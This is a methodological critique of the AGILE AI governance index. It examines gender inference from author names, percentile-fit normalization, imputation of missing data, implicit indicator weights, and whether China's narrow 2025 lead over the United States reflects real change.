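DBLP does not record authors' gender, so the team infers it from their names with software based on an international name dictionary. For authors whose gender the software can't identify, the team assumes that 22.9% are women, whatever their country.

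This matters most for China. In the 2024 edition, the software identified 32% of authors in China as men and 27% as women, which leaves about 41% unidentified. Zeng and colleagues reported 1.2 men per woman, the most balanced ratio of the 14 countries, but this figure ignores the unidentified authors. With the 22.9% rule, women would make up about 36% of authors in China, or one woman for every 1.7 men. (The calculation uses the published shares and is not in the report.)

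The true share of women among China's authors could be from 27%, if all unidentified authors were men, to 68%, if all were women. In Italy, which came third, the range is only 25% to 28%. China would therefore probably still rank favorably even if most of its unidentified authors were men, as long as the software classifies the other names correctly.

It is uncertain how accurately the software infers gender from names. Chinese characters often indicate whether a name is a man's or a woman's, but this information is lost when the name is written in Latin letters. Zeng and colleagues warn in the 2025 edition that results "may be affected by ambiguities in gender-neutral or culturally variable names." The four countries with the best gender balance in that edition were Thailand, China, Indonesia and Singapore. This may be a real pattern, or the software may handle Asian names differently.

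The same problem affects the trend over time. Zeng and colleagues report that the number of men per woman among AI authors fell from 4.0 in 2017 to 2.2 in 2025, and conclude that more women are taking part in AI research. But the overall ratio could fall without changing in any country if authors in China made up a growing share of the total.

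## How raw data become a score and a rank

The indicators start out in different units, such as papers, dollars, survey percentages and yes-or-no answers. The AGILE team converts them to a scale from 0 to 100, estimates missing values, and averages the results to get dimension scores, pillar scores and a total score.

### The basic formula

Yes-or-no indicators score 0 or 100 directly. For most other data, the team starts with what it calls simple normalization:

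Score = 25 × (x − mean) / σ + 50

Here x is the country's figure, the mean covers all countries in the index, and σ measures how widely their figures vary. The score is 50 at the mean, 75 at one σ above it, and 100 at two σ above it. The team limits scores to between 0 and 100.

Zeng and colleagues call σ the variance in both editions, but they surely mean the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which they use in the 2024 edition's worked example. If they had used the variance, all 14 countries in the example would have scored between 49.8 and 51.2.

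### Percentile-fit normalization, step by step

The example uses the number of important machine learning systems in each country. The United States had 255, the United Kingdom 54, and three countries had none. The mean is 32.1 and the standard deviation is 67.0, mostly because of the United States. With one country so far ahead, the simple formula puts the other countries' scores close together. China, with 44 systems, gets 54 points, and Japan, with two, gets 39.

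Percentile-fit normalization is meant to fix this. Zeng and colleagues describe it only briefly. They standardize the scores, remove the top group, and repeat the process on the remaining countries until they have four groups. The targets and cut-offs below are reconstructed from their figures and reproduce them to within a point.

| Pass | Target mean | Target spread | Countries that keep their score and leave |
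|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | Above 75: United States |
| 2 | 37.5 | 18.75 | Above 50: United Kingdom, Canada, China |
| 3 | 25 | 12.5 | Above 25: Germany, France, Singapore |
| 4 | 12.5 | 6.25 | All the rest |

Each pass uses the same formula with a new mean and standard deviation for the countries still in the pool. Without the United States, for example, the mean falls to 15 systems and the standard deviation to 20.1. China's score in the second pass is 18.75 × (44 − 15) / 20.1 + 37.5, or about 65. That is above 50, so China leaves the pool with 65 points. Japan stays in the pool until the last pass and ends with 15.

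| Country | Systems | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 100 | – | – | – | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 58 | 74 | – | – | 74 |
| China | 44 | 54 | 65 | – | – | 65 |
| Germany | 17 | 44 | 40 | 49 | – | 49 |
| Italy | 4 | 40 | 27 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Japan | 2 | 39 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 15 |

The three countries without any systems get 7 in the fourth pass but 0 as their final score. The methodology doesn't explain this last step.

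The final scores separate the countries much better than the first pass does, but they also turn tiny differences at the bottom into large gaps. Italy's lead of two systems over Japan is worth 8 points, almost as much as the United Kingdom's lead of ten systems over China. A single research group could therefore noticeably change a small country's score.

The procedure may give a country a lower score for doing better. In the reconstruction, if Germany had 29 systems instead of 17, it would score 49.5 in the second pass, stay in the pool, and finish the third pass with 55.5. With 30 systems, it would score 50.3 in the second pass and leave the pool with that score, about 5 points lower than with 29. The team may have a safeguard against this, but the published rules don't include one.

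### From indicators to the total

When an indicator has both a total and a ratio, such as AI papers and AI papers per person, Zeng and colleagues normalize each and average the two. In their example, a country with 5 points for its total and 3 for its ratio gets 4. Half of such a score thus depends on the country's size.

The team next averages the indicators in each dimension and standardizes the result again, so that the mean returns to 50. Dimensions based on surveys and governance tools keep their plain averages. Each pillar's score is the average of its dimension scores.

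The published results for 2025 do not fit this description. If both dimensions of the governance environment pillar had a mean of 50, the pillar's mean would also be 50, even after the risk exposure score is subtracted from 100. But both income groups average above 70 on this pillar and no more than 48 on development. Capping scores at 100 could lower a mean by a few points, but it can't explain averages above 70. The team probably did not standardize every dimension as described, and outsiders can't reproduce the totals without knowing which dimensions were standardized.

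### Missing data

The two editions fill gaps differently. In 2024, when one of several data series within an indicator was missing, the team used the average of the others. When a whole indicator was missing, it went through four steps:

1. Enter 50 as a temporary score.
2. Calculate the country's dimension score and estimate its rank.
3. Take the average score of countries with a similar estimated rank.
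4. Use that average in place of the 50.

Zeng and colleagues write that experiments showed this method does not push scores too far up or down, but they don't publish the experiments.

The 2025 AGILE Index fills in a missing value by multiplying the previous year's value by the indicator's average growth rate across all countries. If there is no earlier value, a missing indicator gets the average of the other indicators in its dimension, and a missing dimension gets the average of the other dimensions in its pillar.

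This second method gives the same score as leaving the gap empty. If a country scores 60, 70 and 80 on three indicators and lacks the fourth, its average is 70, and filling the gap with 70 does not change it. The only effect is that each available indicator counts for a third of the dimension instead of a quarter.

Missing data can have a large effect on AI Social Acceptance (D14). Three of its four indicators use the Ipsos survey, which covers 32 countries, so at least eight of the 40 countries in the index have no Ipsos data from that edition. One of the three also uses OECD data. If a country has no data from either source and no earlier figures, its whole D14 score comes from IBM's 2022 data on companies' willingness to adopt AI, which then counts for 5% of the country's total score instead of 1.25%.

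Missing data may also favor some countries over others. People in poorer countries tend to be more positive about AI, so a poorer country outside the survey probably does not get points that similar countries in the survey receive. The 2025 methodology does not list which values are estimates.

### How much each indicator counts

The index publishes no weights for individual indicators, but the averaging implies them. The indicator for a comprehensive AI law (D11.1) is one of three in its dimension, and that dimension is one of seven in its pillar. There are four pillars, so the indicator's effective weight is 1/3 × 1/7 × 1/4, or about 1.2%. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

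| Indicator | Effective weight, 2025 |
|---|---|
| D4.1 Recorded AI incidents | 12.5% |
| D3.1 Private investment in AI | 4.2% |
| D5.1 General quality of governance | 4.2% |
| D8.1 National AI principles | 3.6% |
| D16.1 Open models and datasets | 2.5% |
| D1.1 AI publications | 2.1% |
| D11.1 Comprehensive AI law | 1.2% |
| D15.1 Gender ratio of AI researchers | 1.0% |
| D6.1 National AI strategy | 0.9% |

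Some of these weights are hard to defend. The count of recorded incidents, which is subject to reporting bias, carries more weight than legislation, standards and impact assessment combined (10.7%). A list of national AI principles counts three times as much as a comprehensive AI law. Public and corporate acceptance of AI (5%) counts for more than the three indicators on AI laws combined (3.6%).

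These differences come from how many indicators each dimension has. If the team split D4 into two indicators, the incident count's weight would halve, even if nobody had decided that incidents matter less.

Plain averages are common in this field. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index also use them, according to Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*. Users of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool can adjust its default weights to see how much a ranking depends on them.

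An indicator's effective weight is only a rough guide to its influence on the ranking, because that influence also depends on how much countries' scores on the indicator differ. For example, the indicator for having an AI strategy (D6.1) adds 0.9 points to all 40 countries' totals, so it changes no ranks.

Standardizing a dimension a second time also affects its influence. Averaging several indicators usually pulls countries' scores closer together, because few countries lead on every indicator. The second standardization spreads the scores back out to a standard deviation of about 25. If the averages had a standard deviation of 15, each one-point difference between countries would grow to about 1.7 points.

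The exempt dimensions keep their original spread, which can be much wider than that of the standardized dimensions. If half of the countries have AI principles, the standard deviation of D8 is about 50. D8 then separates countries about twice as much as a standardized dimension of the same weight.

Scores on the development and instruments pillars each span at least 85 points, so either pillar can separate two countries by more than 21 points in the total score. Zeng and colleagues report that scores on the other two pillars are closer together.

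Environment scores also tend to be lower where scores on the other pillars are higher. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) calculated correlations between the parts of several AI indexes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Environment scores have a correlation of −0.34 with instruments scores and −0.23 with effectiveness scores, so they partly cancel the differences that those pillars create. All four pillars have the same nominal weight, but development and instruments probably influence the ranking most.

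### Why China passed the United States in 2025

China ranked first by a tiny margin. Levy Yeyati lists 2025 totals for several countries, which readers can compare with the 2024 totals from the first edition.

| Country | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 68.5 | 70.1 | +1.6 |
| United States | 72.3 | 69.9 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 61.4 | 67.6 | +6.2 |
| India | 48.1 | 41.0 | −7.1 |

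The United States went from leading by 3.8 points to trailing by 0.2. The repeal of Executive Order 14110, which Zeng and colleagues cite to explain the American fall, can account for only a small part of this 4-point change.

If a country's D11.1 score drops from 100 to 50, the score for a draft law, its total falls by 0.6 points. Even a drop to 0 would lower the total by only 1.2 points.

But the gap is so small that another 0.6 points would have raised the United States to 70.5 and kept it in first place. The explanation may therefore account for the change in rank but for little of the change in scores.

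However, it works only if the United States lost points on D11.1, but the team's scoring rules cite the country as an example of a full score.

The repeal could have affected other indicators instead, but Zeng and colleagues mention only one lower indicator score and connect it to legislation. Governance bodies, AI principles, impact assessment, and standards and certification each have an effective weight of 3.6%, so losing any of them would lower the American score by more than it actually fell.

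The move from 14 to 40 countries may have mattered more. Suppose 26 countries without any important machine learning systems joined the 2024 example. The mean would fall from 32.1 to 11.3, and China's score in the first pass would rise from 54 to 70, although it had developed nothing new. The United States would stay at 100, because it was already at the cut-off. Its lead would shrink from 46 points to 30. (This is a calculation from the basic formula, with invented countries.)

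The countries actually added do have some AI systems, and the later passes complicate the effect. Still, a larger pool of countries can narrow the American lead wherever the United States already scores 100.

The team also replaced the Tortoise data and changed several indicators. India shows how much such changes can matter. In 2024, it scored 66 on governance effectiveness, second to China's 82 among the 14 countries. In 2025, it was one of the Foundation Seekers, with relatively low scores on all four pillars. India seems unlikely to have changed that much in about a year and a half.

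The United Kingdom's and India's scores changed by 6 or 7 points, so a swing of 4 points at the top is weak evidence of real change. To measure real change, the team would need to recalculate the 2024 scores with the 2025 sources and rules, at least for the original 14 countries.

The contradiction about American law appears in the pre-release version of 8 July 2025, which carried a warning that the final release might contain updates. Zeng and colleagues submitted a revised version on 30 July. China is still first in Levy Yeyati's figures, published that November.

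### What other rankings find

China's rank varies far more across indexes than that of the United States. In the seven indexes that Levy Yeyati compared, China ranks anywhere from 1st in the AGILE Index to 32nd in the Global Index on Responsible AI, while the highest and lowest American ranks are only four places apart. The indexes measure different things, so this spread doesn't show that AGILE is wrong about China, but AGILE is the only one of the seven that ranks China first.

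The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* from Fudan University in Shanghai puts the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). In that index's report, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describes AGILE as more like a diagnostic tool for the maturity of a country's governance. A gap of 0.2 points matters little for that purpose.

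### The missing sensitivity analysis

Neither edition of the AGILE Index has a limitations section or a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the results change when the producers make different but equally reasonable choices. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends testing the selection of indicators, the normalization method, the treatment of missing data, the weights and the way of combining scores.

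The AGILE Index team could recalculate the ranking several thousand times and publish a range of ranks for each country. The runs could, for example, include or omit the incident count, use simple instead of percentile-fit normalization, and change the pillar weights. China and the United States might well trade places many times, since a 1.6-point difference on AI Risk Exposure alone is enough to close the gap between them. India's place in the lower part of the table is probably more secure, because its total is almost 30 points below theirs.
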